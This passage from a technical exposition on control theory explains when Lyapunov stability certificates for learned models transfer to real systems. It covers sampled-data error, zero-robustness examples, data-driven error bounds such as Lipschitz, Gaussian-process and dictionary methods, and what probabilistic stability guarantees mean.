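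The policy divides by T, so its actions grow as T shrinks. The error T²|u|/2 equals (T/2)|x₁ + 2x₂|, which shrinks only in proportion to T. The model's decrease also shrinks roughly in proportion to T, because √(1 − T) is about 1 − T/2 for small T. Faster sampling therefore never makes the error small relative to the decrease.

The theorem that Nešić and colleagues prove excludes this. It asks for a one-step error of at most Tρ(T), where ρ(T) tends to zero with T, and for a V that falls on the model by at least Tα₃(‖x‖). The distance bounds and the Lipschitz constant M of V, on any compact set that excludes the origin, must not depend on T. The transfer inequality then gives a real decrease of at least

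T(α₃(‖x‖) − Mρ(T)).

For small T this is positive except near the origin, so the system converges to a residual set that shrinks to the origin with T. In this literature, *practical stability* means that the designer can make the residual set as small as desired by choosing T. The proof also shows that V falls in every step that starts or ends with V ≥ d, so no step can start below d and end above it. Nešić and Teel treat target sets instead of the origin in *Set stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear differential inclusions via their approximate discrete-time models*.

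The real system's region of attraction can still be much smaller than the model's. For x' = x³ + u with the policy u = −x − x³, the Euler model is x⁺ = (1 − T)x, which converges from every initial state when T is below 1. In simulations by Nešić and colleagues, the real system converged only from |x| ≤ 5.1 when T was 0.1, and from |x| ≤ 19.1 when T was 0.01. The leading term of the error is 1.5T²|x|³ and the margin is T|x|, so the error exceeds the margin far from the origin.

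However, the predicted trajectory does not have to stay close to the real one. In another example from the same paper, the policy switches off one of its two actions inside a sector of the plane. From the state (1, 0.1), the model moves along the edge of the sector and both coordinates decay. The real system moves just inside the sector, where the second coordinate stays near 0.1 until the first has fallen to about 0.01. By then the model predicts a second coordinate of about 0.001, a hundredth of the real value. V = |x₁| + |x₂| still falls at every step of both trajectories. The transfer inequality compares only single steps from the same state, so errors that accumulate in a long prediction do not affect it.

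### Controllers with no robustness at all

In the cart example, the error was too large for the margin. Some controllers fail under every error, however small, because their Lyapunov function jumps and no finite L exists. The standard examples are the predictive controllers in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004). The group's earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), attributes the problem to constraints on the state, or to constraints on the final predicted state combined with a short planning horizon. Such constraints can make the minimum of the planning objective discontinuous, because a tiny displacement of the state may rule out a plan with a low objective value and leave only one with a high value.

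The following map in the plane shows how this destroys convergence. Let

F̂(x) = (0, ‖x‖) if x₁ ≠ 0, and F̂(x) = (0, 0) if x₁ = 0.

Every trajectory reaches the origin within two steps and never gets further from it than where it started, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. If a constant error δ is added to the first coordinate, the state is never on the line x₁ = 0 after a step, so the second rule never applies again. From the origin the system goes to (δ, 0), (δ, δ), (δ, √2δ), (δ, √3δ) and so on without limit. A trajectory that starts at (δ, 1) moves away from the origin forever, even if δ is a millionth.

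The model does have a Lyapunov function. Let V(x) = ‖x‖ on the line x₁ = 0 and V(x) = 2‖x‖ elsewhere. V falls by exactly ‖x‖ at every step, a large margin, but it doubles as soon as the state leaves the line. No continuous V could have a uniform margin here. The model takes (ε, y) to (0, √(ε² + y²)), so for y > 0, V would have to fall by at least some fixed γ > 0 for all small ε. Both states tend to (0, y) as ε tends to zero, so continuity would require V(0, y) ≤ V(0, y) − γ, which is impossible.

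### Why a continuous Lyapunov function is enough

Suppose that V is continuous, though the policy need not be, and that V falls on the model by at least γ wherever b ≤ V(x) ≤ c. A continuous function is uniformly continuous on a compact set, so there is an ē > 0 such that moving a state by at most ē changes V by less than γ/2. Under any model error up to ē, V still falls by more than γ/2 throughout the band, and a step from below the band ends with V below b + γ/2. All trajectories from Ω_c therefore converge to a small sublevel set. Since b and γ can be as small as we like, this residual set shrinks to the target as the error shrinks.

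Kellett and Teel (2005), in *On the Robustness of KL-stability for Difference Inclusions*, prove the general result that a continuous Lyapunov function implies robust stability. They also prove that robust stability is equivalent to the existence of a smooth Lyapunov function. Teel and Praly (2000), in *A Smooth Lyapunov Function from a Class-KL Estimate*, had proved the corresponding equivalence in continuous time. For predictive controllers, according to Kuntz and Rawlings, Grimm and colleagues showed that a continuous optimal cost is sufficient for robust stability. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* takes three of the fragile examples and replaces their hard constraints with penalties, so that a small violation incurs a small penalty instead of being forbidden.

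One can also test a discontinuous map without a V, by closing it as in the extension of LaSalle's principle. Closing the map in the plane gives each state (0, y) with y > 0 a second successor, itself. The closed map can stay there forever, which shows that the original map's stability is fragile. Kellett and Teel (2002), in *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations*, prove that all trajectories of such a closed map converge stably to the origin exactly when the map has a smooth Lyapunov function. *Safe-by-Design*, a 2025 paper by Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, applies the same idea in continuous time to a predictive controller for spacecraft. Its stability proof uses a smooth V and covers every motion whose velocity is a limit or mixture of the velocities at nearby states.

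Jumps in the policy also matter when the state is measured with error. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, writes the disturbed closed loop as x⁺ = f(x, π(x + ν)) + d, where ν is the measurement error. In the running example this gives x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7ν + d(x), so a measurement error of 0.1 has the same effect as a model error of 0.07. At a jump in the policy, however, even an arbitrarily small measurement error can produce a very different action, and e(x) must include the full resulting difference in the next state.

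Neural Lyapunov functions with ReLU or tanh units are Lipschitz, so a certificate with a uniform margin outside a small core always tolerates some model error, but the theorems do not guarantee that the tolerated error is large. For example, Kuntz and Rawlings recount that the closed loop in linear-quadratic control always stays stable under some change in the gain, but that John Doyle and others found examples in which that change is arbitrarily small. An engineer therefore needs values of m(x), L and e(x) for the system at hand.

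## Error bounds drawn from data and what they assume

The margin m(x) and the Lipschitz constant L depend only on the model, the policy and V, so an engineer can compute both. The error bound e(x) depends on the real system, so it has to come from measurements. In the running example, every step gives a measurement of d(x).

### Why measurements alone bound nothing

Suppose the engineer measures d exactly at the 17 whole-number states from −8 to 8 and finds 0 each time. The model looks perfect. But the function d(x) = 0.2 sin(πx) is also zero at every whole number, and it turns the closed loop into

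x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.2 sin(πx).

Near the origin this is roughly x⁺ = 1.13x. The origin is unstable, and every nonzero state settles at about 0.36 or −0.36.

Replacing the factor 0.2 with a million would not change any of the measurements. The same problem affects every finite dataset, because a smooth bump of any height fits between the samples. Holding back some of the data as a test set can show that large errors are rare, but it cannot rule them out, because the test set is also finite and leaves gaps.

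Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, and *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) makes the same point about estimating the worst-case model error. Every error bound therefore combines data with an assumption about how the dynamics behave between samples.

### Lipschitz bounds

The simplest assumption is that the real dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant. Zhou and colleagues train a neural network φ to imitate the unknown rate of change f, and then bound its error as follows. Let z = (x, u) be any state and action, and let y be the nearest sample, at a distance of at most r. Let K_f and K_φ be Lipschitz constants of f and φ, and let α be the network's largest error at any sample. Then

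‖f(z) − φ(z)‖ ≤ ‖f(z) − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − φ(y)‖ + ‖φ(y) − φ(z)‖

≤ K_f r + α + K_φ r.

The first term is how much the real dynamics can change between the sample and z, the second is the error at the sample, and the third is how much the network can change on the way back. The error bound is therefore

e = α + (K_f + K_φ)r.

The certificate remains valid if the error e is less than β/M, where β is again the decrease required on the model and M bounds the gradient of V. In one experiment, a unicycle follows a circular path, with K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, r = 0.0001 and α = 0.007. The bound on e is (45 + 108) × 0.0001 + 0.007 = 0.0223. With β = 0.1 and M = 4.43, the largest error allowed is 0.0226, so the condition holds by a small margin.

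An inverted pendulum passes by a similar margin, with a bound of 0.0384 against a limit of 0.0392. More than four-fifths of that bound comes from K_φ, which is 634, while the pendulum's own constant, K_f, is 33. The error f − φ may vary far more slowly than K_f + K_φ allows, since the slopes of a good model mostly match those of the system, but an engineer who doesn't know f cannot count on this.

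The method assumes that K_f is known, and in the experiments Zhou and colleagues calculate it from the true equations. For example, the pendulum's value of 33.214 is the norm of the derivatives of its equation of motion, which contain its exact mass, length and friction. For a real machine, an engineer could use the worst case over plausible ranges of these quantities, provided that the form of the equation is right.

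### What a wrong Lipschitz constant does

In the running example, the engineer can bound d directly. All 17 measurements are zero, and every state between −8 and 8 is within 0.5 of a sample. If d has Lipschitz constant κ, then |d(x)| ≤ 0.5κ. The function 0.2 sin(πx) has κ = 0.63, which gives |d(x)| ≤ 0.31 and a residual set from −0.63 to 0.63. This set does contain the points ±0.36 where the real system settles.

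If the engineer instead assumes κ = 0.1, the bound drops to 0.05 and the residual set shrinks to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The proof contains no mistake, but its conclusion is false because the real system leaves that interval whenever it starts from a nonzero state inside it. Overestimating κ is less harmful. With κ = 5, the conclusion is true, but the residual set runs from −5 to 5, which is too wide to be of much use.

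The steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant κ, and here it is zero. The measurements can therefore show that a proposed value of κ is too small, but not that it is large enough.

### The number of samples

For an oscillator with two state variables and no action, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples on a square of side 3. A regular grid with that many samples would have a spacing of 0.001. Randomly placed samples leave larger gaps, with some states about 0.002 from the nearest sample.

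The number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid of spacing 0.01 on a unit cube has about 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. The grids used to check a certificate grow in the same way, but their points require only computation, while each sample requires a measurement on the real machine. At a thousand measurements per second, 10¹² of them would take about 32 years.

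Actions add dimensions to the region that the samples must cover. For the unicycle, the states lie within 0.8 of the target and the steering input lies between −5 and 5. Covering this three-dimensional region with balls of radius r = 0.0001 takes at least 4.8 × 10¹² samples. Zhou and colleagues describe sampling states and actions over their full ranges, so it is doubtful that their data were dense enough for this radius. Sampling only the actions that the policy takes would reduce the minimum to about 64 million, but the engineer would have to collect new data whenever the policy changed. Zhou and colleagues did have the true equations, however, and report that all their Lyapunov functions were valid for those equations.

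### Noise, and the region near the target

These data were also free of noise, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. Computing the bound requires the state's rate of change at each sample, but a real sensor usually measures only the state. If the sensor reads a position every 0.01 seconds with an error of up to 0.001, the velocity computed from two readings can be wrong by up to 0.2, about nine times the whole error bound for the unicycle.

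If the noise has a known bound E, each measurement yᵢ of a scalar function g at zᵢ still confines its value at every other point z:

yᵢ − E − K‖z − zᵢ‖ ≤ g(z) ≤ yᵢ + E + K‖z − zᵢ‖,

where K is a Lipschitz constant of g. The true value lies in all of these intervals at once, so the engineer can intersect them. For example, let E = 0.01 and K = 0.1, and suppose the engineer measures d as 0.05 at x = 1 and 0.02 at x = 2. At x = 1.5 the first measurement allows values from −0.01 to 0.11, and the second allows values from −0.04 to 0.08. Together they show that d(1.5) is between −0.01 and 0.08. Control engineers call this approach *set membership identification*.

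A Lipschitz bound of this kind does not tend to zero at the target, so by itself it proves convergence only to a residual set. To prove convergence to the origin, Zhou and colleagues assume that the linear approximation there is known and that a quadratic certificate based on it covers the unchecked core. If the assumed linear approximation is wrong, the origin may be unstable, as it is under 0.2 sin(πx).

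### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function g. Before any measurements, it treats the values of g at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal with mean zero. The covariance between g(z) and g(z') is given by a *kernel* k(z, z'), which the engineer chooses. A common choice is

k(z, z') = exp(−‖z − z'‖²/2),

which is 1 when the inputs coincide and about 0.01 when they are 3 apart. Nearby values of g are therefore closely related, and distant ones almost independent.

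After n measurements y with noise of standard deviation σ, the value g(z) is still normal, with mean and variance

μₙ(z) = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y,

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

G holds the kernel values between pairs of sampled inputs, and the vector k holds those between z and each sampled input. The *posterior mean* μₙ is the model, and the *posterior deviation* σₙ measures the uncertainty. With a single measurement at x = 1 and σ = 0.1, the deviation is 0.1 at x = 1, 0.80 at x = 2 and almost 1 at x = 4.

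The variance depends on where the engineer measured but not on the measured values y. A surprising measurement therefore moves the mean but does not increase the variance, unless the engineer also changes the kernel or the noise level.

### From posterior deviation to error bound

Turning σₙ into a bound on the error requires an assumption about g. The usual one concerns the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), which consists of sums g(z) = Σ αᵢk(zᵢ, z) and their limits. The norm of such a sum is given by

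‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

and the assumption is that ‖g‖ ≤ B for a known number B. Tall or steep functions have large norms. For the kernel above, a function with norm at most B never exceeds B in size and has Lipschitz constant B, so the assumption is stronger than a Lipschitz bound.

Suppose first that the measurements are exact. The posterior mean is then a weighted sum Σ wᵢg(zᵢ) of the measured values. In this space g(z) equals the inner product of g with the function k(z, ·), so the error g(z) − μₙ(z) is the inner product of g with

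k(z, ·) − Σ wᵢk(zᵢ, ·).

The norm of this last function is exactly σₙ(z). An inner product is at most the product of the two norms, which gives

|g(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ Bσₙ(z).

With the same 17 exact zeros and B = 1, σₙ is about 0.07 midway between two samples near the origin, so |d(0.5)| ≤ 0.07. The Lipschitz constant implied by B = 1 gives only |d(0.5)| ≤ 0.5. The stronger assumption makes the bound about seven times smaller, which is why Gaussian processes need far fewer samples.

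Noise adds a second term. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the bound is

‖f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)‖₁ ≤ βₙσₙ(x, u), with βₙ = B + 4σ√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σₙ adds up the deviations of all the state variables and the norm on the left adds up the absolute errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all states, actions and numbers of measurements at once. The noise must be σ-*sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Noise that has mean zero and always lies between −σ and σ qualifies. The *information capacity* γₙ is the most that n measurements could reveal about the unknown function, and so reflects how varied the functions in the space are. For common kernels it grows more slowly than n.

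βₙ is much more sensitive to the norm bound B than to the confidence level. With B = 1, σ = 0.1, γₙ = 10 and δ = 0.01, βₙ is 2.58. Making the failure probability δ a hundred times smaller raises it only to 2.80, because δ enters through the square root of a logarithm, whereas raising B from 1 to 5 adds 4.

### The Bayesian reading

Another approach is to treat g as a random function drawn from the Gaussian process. At any single state, g then lies within two posterior standard deviations of the mean with a probability of about 95 per cent, and no norm bound B is needed. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes a uniform error bound under this assumption. It notes that the unknown function is then not deterministic and does not belong to the RKHS, so the Bayesian assumption is not a weaker form of the norm bound.

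The Bayesian probability applies across a population of machines whose errors follow the chosen kernel. An engineer usually has one machine with one fixed error function, and may have chosen the kernel for convenience. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) considers a fixed unknown function a better description of many control problems, and the survey recommends non-Bayesian bounds when safety guarantees must be robust.

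In practice many researchers use neither bound as derived. Berkenkamp and colleagues find the theoretical intervals too conservative and set βₙ = 2 in their experiments, which gives high confidence at each state separately but not at all states jointly. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine SafeOpt, a family of algorithms for tuning a controller without trying unsafe settings. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretical factor with a heuristic, usually the constant 2, which removes the theoretical guarantee. In their numerical experiments the true function sometimes left the resulting intervals by a wide margin, even in fairly benign cases. They also argue that conservatism is now a weaker reason to use a heuristic, since a newer rigorous bound gives intervals only slightly wider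 than the common heuristics do.

### Where the norm bound comes from

That newer bound still requires B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues consider it mostly harmless to assume that the function belongs to the RKHS, but they call the need for a known norm bound a severe limitation. Engineers can often relate a Lipschitz constant to masses and forces, but the researchers know of no current way to derive an upper bound on the RKHS norm from such physical knowledge. When they gave the algorithm a norm bound that was too small, its use led to significant safety violations.

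This can happen in the running example, where the function of smallest norm that fits the 17 zeros is the zero function, so the data suggest a very small B. But a function that is zero at the whole numbers and 0.2 at x = 0.5 has a norm of nearly 3. An engineer who assumes B = 1 excludes this function and gets a bound of 0.07 where the true error may be 0.2.

Several recent papers try to estimate B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from data with statistical guarantees, and uses the estimate to tune policies on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* starts from the norm of the smallest-norm function that fits the data. This norm rises as samples are added but never exceeds the true norm, so the paper infers the true norm from how fast the approximation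 error falls with more samples. It assumes that the function can be sampled safely and without noise, as when an engineer approximates a controller that a computer can evaluate at will. Measurements of unknown dynamics rarely meet these conditions.

No such method can avoid all assumptions, because functions of arbitrarily large norm can fit any finite dataset. The 2025 survey describes the problem as largely unsolved. Work on other parts of the bound does not solve it. For example, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) speeds up the computation by replacing the kernel with a finite set of functions, but its error bound still requires B and adds a term for the part of the unknown function that the finite set cannot represent.

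The noise assumption also matters. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares its new bound with two earlier ones on a safe-control problem with up to 1,000 measurements. The oldest of the three, published by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori in 2013, gave the lowest success rate. So a valid bound can be too wide for the controller to find an action it can prove safe.

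Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm that does not need B. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose promising settings, and determines which settings are safe from a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound, both assumed known. The engineer can then tune βₙ freely, since safety no longer depends on it. The algorithm performed well on synthetic functions, but its safety depends on the Lipschitz constant, which, like B, cannot be confirmed from data.

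### Known basis functions

An engineer who knows the form of the equations needs much less data. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that

f(x, u) = A Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions, the *dictionary*, and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. For a pendulum, the dictionary contains the angle, its sine, the angular velocity and the torque. It may also contain functions that the real equations do not use, since their coefficients can be zero.

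The engineer collects the measured rates of change in a matrix X and the dictionary's values at the same samples in a matrix Z₀. Without noise, X = AZ₀. If the rows of Z₀ are linearly independent, then A = XZ₀†, where Z₀† is a right inverse of Z₀, and the model is exact everywhere, even at states that were not sampled. If the samples are well chosen, the engineer needs only as many as there are functions in the dictionary. Hu and colleagues used 300 samples for the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, and 50 for a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air.

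With noise, many matrices fit the data. Write X = AZ₀ + D, where D contains the unknown measurement errors, and suppose the engineer knows a matrix Δ such that DDᵀ is at most ΔΔᵀ. The true coefficients are A = (X − D)Z₀† for some admissible D. V must therefore fall for every admissible D, which is certain if

∇V·XZ₀†Z + ‖Δᵀ∇V‖·‖Z₀†Z‖ < 0

at every state outside the target. The first term is the rate of change of V on the estimated model, and the second is the most that the noise could add to it. This is the transfer inequality again, with an error bound proportional to ‖Z₀†Z‖. If the dictionary functions are all zero at the target, the error bound vanishes there too, so the proof can give convergence to a point. Hu and colleagues use a slightly stricter condition that replaces the product by

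½(λ‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + ‖Z₀†Z‖²/λ),

which is never smaller, and they train the constant λ > 0 together with the policy and V.

In the running example, suppose the engineer knows that d(x) = ax and that measurement errors are at most 0.1. A measurement of 0.1 at x = 2 puts a between 0 and 0.1, and a measurement of 0.5 at x = 8 narrows this range to between 0.05 and 0.075. For every remaining value of a, x⁺ is between 0.55x and 0.575x, so the two measurements are enough to certify that V = |x| falls at every nonzero state.

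### What the experiments prove

Hu and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, using 50 noisy samples with errors of up to 0.01. The test covered angles up to 3.14 radians and angular velocities up to 2. The solver dReal verified the condition outside a core of radius 0.05, measured in rescaled coordinates. A local quadratic certificate covered the core, which their calculation allowed to have a radius of up to 0.21. The margin was smaller for the magnet, where the core radius was 0.04 and the limit was 0.062.

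These limits depend on how fast the slope of the closed loop can change near the target. Hu and colleagues estimate this rate by taking the largest second derivative over a dense sample of states, so the last step of the certificate is tested but not proved. Interval arithmetic could supply a true upper bound on the second derivative.

More data do not necessarily make their certificate easier to obtain. For T samples with n state variables and errors of up to ρ, they set Δ to √(nT)ρ times the identity matrix, which grows with T. They report that certification becomes harder as T increases, although it still succeeded with 1,000 samples. If new samples are as varied as the old ones, Z₀† shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so the product in the condition stays about the same at best. Intersecting the intervals from separate measurements, as in the example with a, uses the noise bound more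 fully, because each new measurement can narrow the range but never widen it.

### An incomplete dictionary

The engineer can check that the rows of Z₀ are independent, but not that the dictionary is complete. Suppose the dictionary for d consists of x and x³. The 17 exact zeros then make both coefficients zero, so the estimate of d is zero everywhere. If the real error is 0.2 sin(πx), the resulting certificate of convergence to the origin is false. If the dictionary had included sin(πx), its row in Z₀ would have been all zeros, the rank check would have failed, and the engineer would have known that other samples were needed.

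A missing term can also make the data look noisy, and an engineer might enlarge Δ until the model fits. This does not make the certificate valid, because the larger Δ only widens the range of coefficients, and none of the certified models contains the missing function. For example, if a joint sticks at low speed, a dictionary without a term for sticking cannot represent the effect with any choice of coefficients.

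Hu and colleagues discuss an alternative that needs no dictionary. It approximates the dynamics by a Taylor polynomial around the target and treats the remainder as a bounded error. The engineer must then know a bound on the remainder, and since this bound grows with distance from the target, the guarantee is only local.

An error in the noise bound has a similar effect to a missing term, because the true coefficients may then lie outside the certified range. A sensor's specification can justify a noise bound, but a sample of quiet measurements can't rule out a larger error later.

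### The spread of neural networks

Neural networks can also estimate their own uncertainty. An *ensemble* is several networks trained on the same data from different initial parameters, and the spread of their predictions is the estimate. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its parameters or predictions instead of single values. Both are convenient for systems with many state variables, where the other methods need too much data or computation.

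The spread of an ensemble measures how much the result of training depends on the random initial parameters, not how far the predictions are from the real system. Ten networks trained on the 17 zeros may all predict values near zero between the samples. Their spread at x = 0.5 would then be small, even if the real error there were 0.2. Multiplying the spread by a safety factor helps little where the networks all make the same mistake.

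In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) build a certificate on a Bayesian recurrent network. Their fundamental assumption is that the model's predictions contain the real next state with high probability, which they say is difficult to meet in practice for most neural networks. To reduce the risk, they add a term to the training loss that pushes the predicted deviation away from the data towards a maximum that the designers choose. If the real error is larger than that maximum suggests, the predicted range can miss the real next state.

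Another term in their loss penalises increases in predicted uncertainty on the training data when the network is retrained. This keeps successive models consistent, but it also discourages widening the predicted error range when the old one is too narrow for new data. A certificate checked against such a network covers the errors that the network predicts. To extend it to the real system, the engineer must assume that the predicted range is wide enough, and this assumption does not rest on a physical constant that could be bounded from the machine's design.

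### Refuting an assumption while the system runs

A controller can keep testing its error bound as the real system runs by checking at every step that the observed next state is within e(x) of the predicted one. In the running example with the mistaken bound of 0.05, the model predicts that the state 0.5 moves to 0.25, but it actually moves to 0.45. This one step shows that the bound is false, and the engineer can raise κ and recompute the residual set.

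Such a check cannot confirm the bound, and it detects a violation only after the step has happened, which is too late if the error is large enough to push the state out of the certified region. It is most useful for errors that appear gradually, such as those caused by motor wear, because the first violations are small and the state is still well inside a sublevel set.

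## What "stable with probability 1 − δ" means

An error bound computed from noisy measurements can be wrong even when all its assumptions are correct. The bound therefore holds only with some probability, usually written 1 − δ, and so does any stability result that uses it. This probability can be the chance of having collected data for which the bound holds, or the chance that the Lyapunov function V decreases at one state, in one step or along one new trajectory. The stability result means something different in each case.

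### One chance for all time

Let E be the event that the error bound is true at every state and action of the region at once:

‖f(x, u) − h(x, u)‖ ≤ e(x, u) for all x in D and all u in U,

where h is the learned model and U is the set of available actions. E is the *confidence event*. The argument for stability has two premises:

1. The confidence event has probability at least 1 − δ.
2. If the confidence event occurs, the target is asymptotically stable for the real system, with Ω_c in its region of attraction.

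Hence the target is asymptotically stable for the real system with probability at least 1 − δ. The first premise comes from the statistics of the data. The second is deterministic and combines the transfer inequality with the verified decrease margin. If the error bound does not vanish at the target, the same argument shows convergence to a residual set.

In the running example, suppose d(x) = ax, and noisy measurements put a between −0.1 and 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence. If a lies in that range, the real closed loop x⁺ = (0.5 + a)x shrinks the state to at most 0.6 of its size at every step. If the noise made the estimate wrong and a is really 0.7, the state grows by 20 per cent per step in every run. Since a stays constant as long as the machine does not change, running the machine for longer adds no risk.

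The probability of stability can be higher than 1 − δ, because the system can be stable even when the error bound is false. With a = 0.3, for example, the bound is false but the state still converges.

If an engineer uses one dataset to certify 1,000 identical machines with δ = 0.01, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the bound is false, but if it is false, it is false for all of them. With a separate dataset for each machine, the expected number of false bounds is at most ten.

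### A new risk at every step

Suppose that V decreases at each step with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps. The chance that it decreases at all of the first 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 steps the chance is about 0.005 per cent, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows. If the controller acts 100 times a second, V will more likely than not fail to decrease at least once in the first ten seconds.

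The 0.999 figure alone doesn't justify any asymptotic claim, because V is certain to rise eventually and could then rise by any amount. Systems with random disturbances can still converge, but the proof must bound both how often V rises and by how much.

### Joint and pointwise confidence

The confidence event requires the bound to hold at all states together. A weaker statement results from changing the order of "for all" and "with probability":

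- Joint: with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every x.
- Pointwise: for every x, the bound holds at x with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the error bound holds with 95 per cent confidence at each of 10,000 grid points. The expected number of points where it fails can be as high as 500, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of no failures is about 10⁻²²³. Many failures may be harmless because the error is still smaller than the decrease margin, but a single large one can invalidate the certificate.

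Pointwise confidence can be high at every state even if no machine is stable. For example, there might be 20 machines and a region divided into 20 bands. On each machine, V falls everywhere except in one band, where the state gets stuck, and that band is different for each machine. If an engineer picks a machine at random, V falls at any given state with probability 95 per cent, but every machine has a band that stops it from reaching the target.

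The same distinction matters for uncertain physical parameters. In *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024) treat parameters such as mass and friction as random, with a distribution that the engineer knows only through samples. They train a policy and V so that V falls with high probability under every distribution close to the samples. This constraint guarantees a stable machine with high probability only if that probability applies to all states jointly, rather than to each state separately.

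The theoretical bound that Berkenkamp and colleagues use is joint, whereas the fixed scaling factor in their experiments gives only pointwise confidence.

### The union bound

The simplest way to get joint confidence from pointwise confidence is the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To keep the probability of any failure across 10,000 grid points to at most 5 per cent, it is enough for each point to fail with probability at most 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005.

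Joint confidence requires a wider error bound at each point. If the errors are normal, 95 per cent confidence at one point requires a bound of about 1.96 standard deviations, while joint confidence at 10,000 points requires 4.56. For a grid of 10¹² points, as in six dimensions, it requires about 7.5. The bound widens slowly because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution, but the decrease margin still has to be more than twice as large as a pointwise calculation gives.

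The union bound often overstates the risk, because the errors at neighbouring states are nearly equal and their bounds tend to fail together. It also covers only the listed states. To cover the states between them, the engineer needs a Lipschitz constant or another assumption about how fast the error can change.

### A policy chosen after seeing the data

A learning algorithm uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to choose a policy that performs well on that model. The confidence event allows this because its definition does not involve a policy. If the bound holds for all states and actions, it holds for the actions π(x) of whichever policy the algorithm chooses.

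A bound tested only along the trajectories of one policy does not have this property. Suppose the real system is

x⁺ = (0.5 + 0.7b)x + bu

with b unknown. The running example's model has b = 1. Under the policy u = −0.7x the terms in b cancel, and the state halves at every step whatever b is. The model therefore predicts every trajectory of this policy perfectly. An optimiser may then prefer u = −1.2x, which reaches the target in one step on the model. On the real system this policy gives x⁺ = (0.5 − 0.5b)x. If b is 4, that is x⁺ = −1.5x, and the state diverges.

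Optimisation also favours policies whose performance the model overestimates. Suppose an engineer compares 100 policies, none of which is stabilising because each actually multiplies V by 1.02 at every step. The engineer estimates this factor for each policy, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.89, and the engineer will choose that policy because it appears to reduce V by 11 per cent per step.

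An ordinary 95 per cent interval extends about 0.10 above the estimate, to 0.99, so the policy wrongly appears to be stabilising. The union bound over 100 policies widens the interval to 0.17 on each side. Its upper end is then 1.07, and the policy correctly fails the test.

There are infinitely many neural policies, so the engineer cannot cover them one at a time with a union bound. A uniform bound on the dynamics avoids this problem because it holds for all policies at once.

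### Repeated updates

Many algorithms alternate between collecting data and changing the policy. If each of 100 updates uses a new error bound with δ = 0.01, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least one bound fails is up to about 63 per cent.

One remedy is to divide δ among the updates. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so if the n-th update has a failure probability of at most 6δ/(π²n²), the total over infinitely many updates is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the thousandth update is allowed a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. For a single normal error, this requires an interval of ±5.8 standard deviations, compared with ±2.6 if there were only one update.

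Berkenkamp and colleagues use a bound that holds for all numbers of measurements at once, so they can prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *every* policy in the infinite sequence has a correct certified region.

Such a bound also lets the engineer stop measuring whenever the certificate passes. With a bound that is valid only for a fixed number of measurements, this would introduce selection bias, because the engineer would tend to stop when noise made the system look stable. If the confidence event occurs, every interval contains the true value, so two intervals for the same quantity that do not overlap prove that the event did not occur.

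### Certificates that fail on a small set of states

Some certificates instead show that V falls at all but a small fraction ε of the states. Random sampling can establish this without a Lipschitz constant, as in the earlier tests of pendulum policies on sampled states.

The exceptional states form the *violating set*, and even a tiny one can stop almost every trajectory. Consider the continuous-time system

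x' = −x(1 − b(x)), with b(x) = max(0, 2 − 200|x − 1|),

on the states from 0 to 8, with V = x and the target 0. The function b is zero except within 0.01 of the state 1. V falls everywhere outside the target except between 0.995 and 1.005, which is 0.125 per cent of the region. But every trajectory that starts above 0.995 converges to 1.005 and never reaches the target. About 88 per cent of the starting states fail because of a trap that 1,000 random samples would miss 29 per cent of the time.

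A trajectory can also fail to reach the target without any resting point in its way. One example is the system x⁺ = 0.14x, y⁺ = 1.001y, with V = x² + y². V falls in about 97 per cent of all directions from the origin and rises only close to the y axis. Since x shrinks quickly, every trajectory with y ≠ 0 moves into the narrow set of directions where V rises, and then diverges. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) gives this example with 1.35 in place of 1.001, so that V rises in nearly half of the directions. The paper notes that changing this factor can make the set of directions where V rises as small as one likes.

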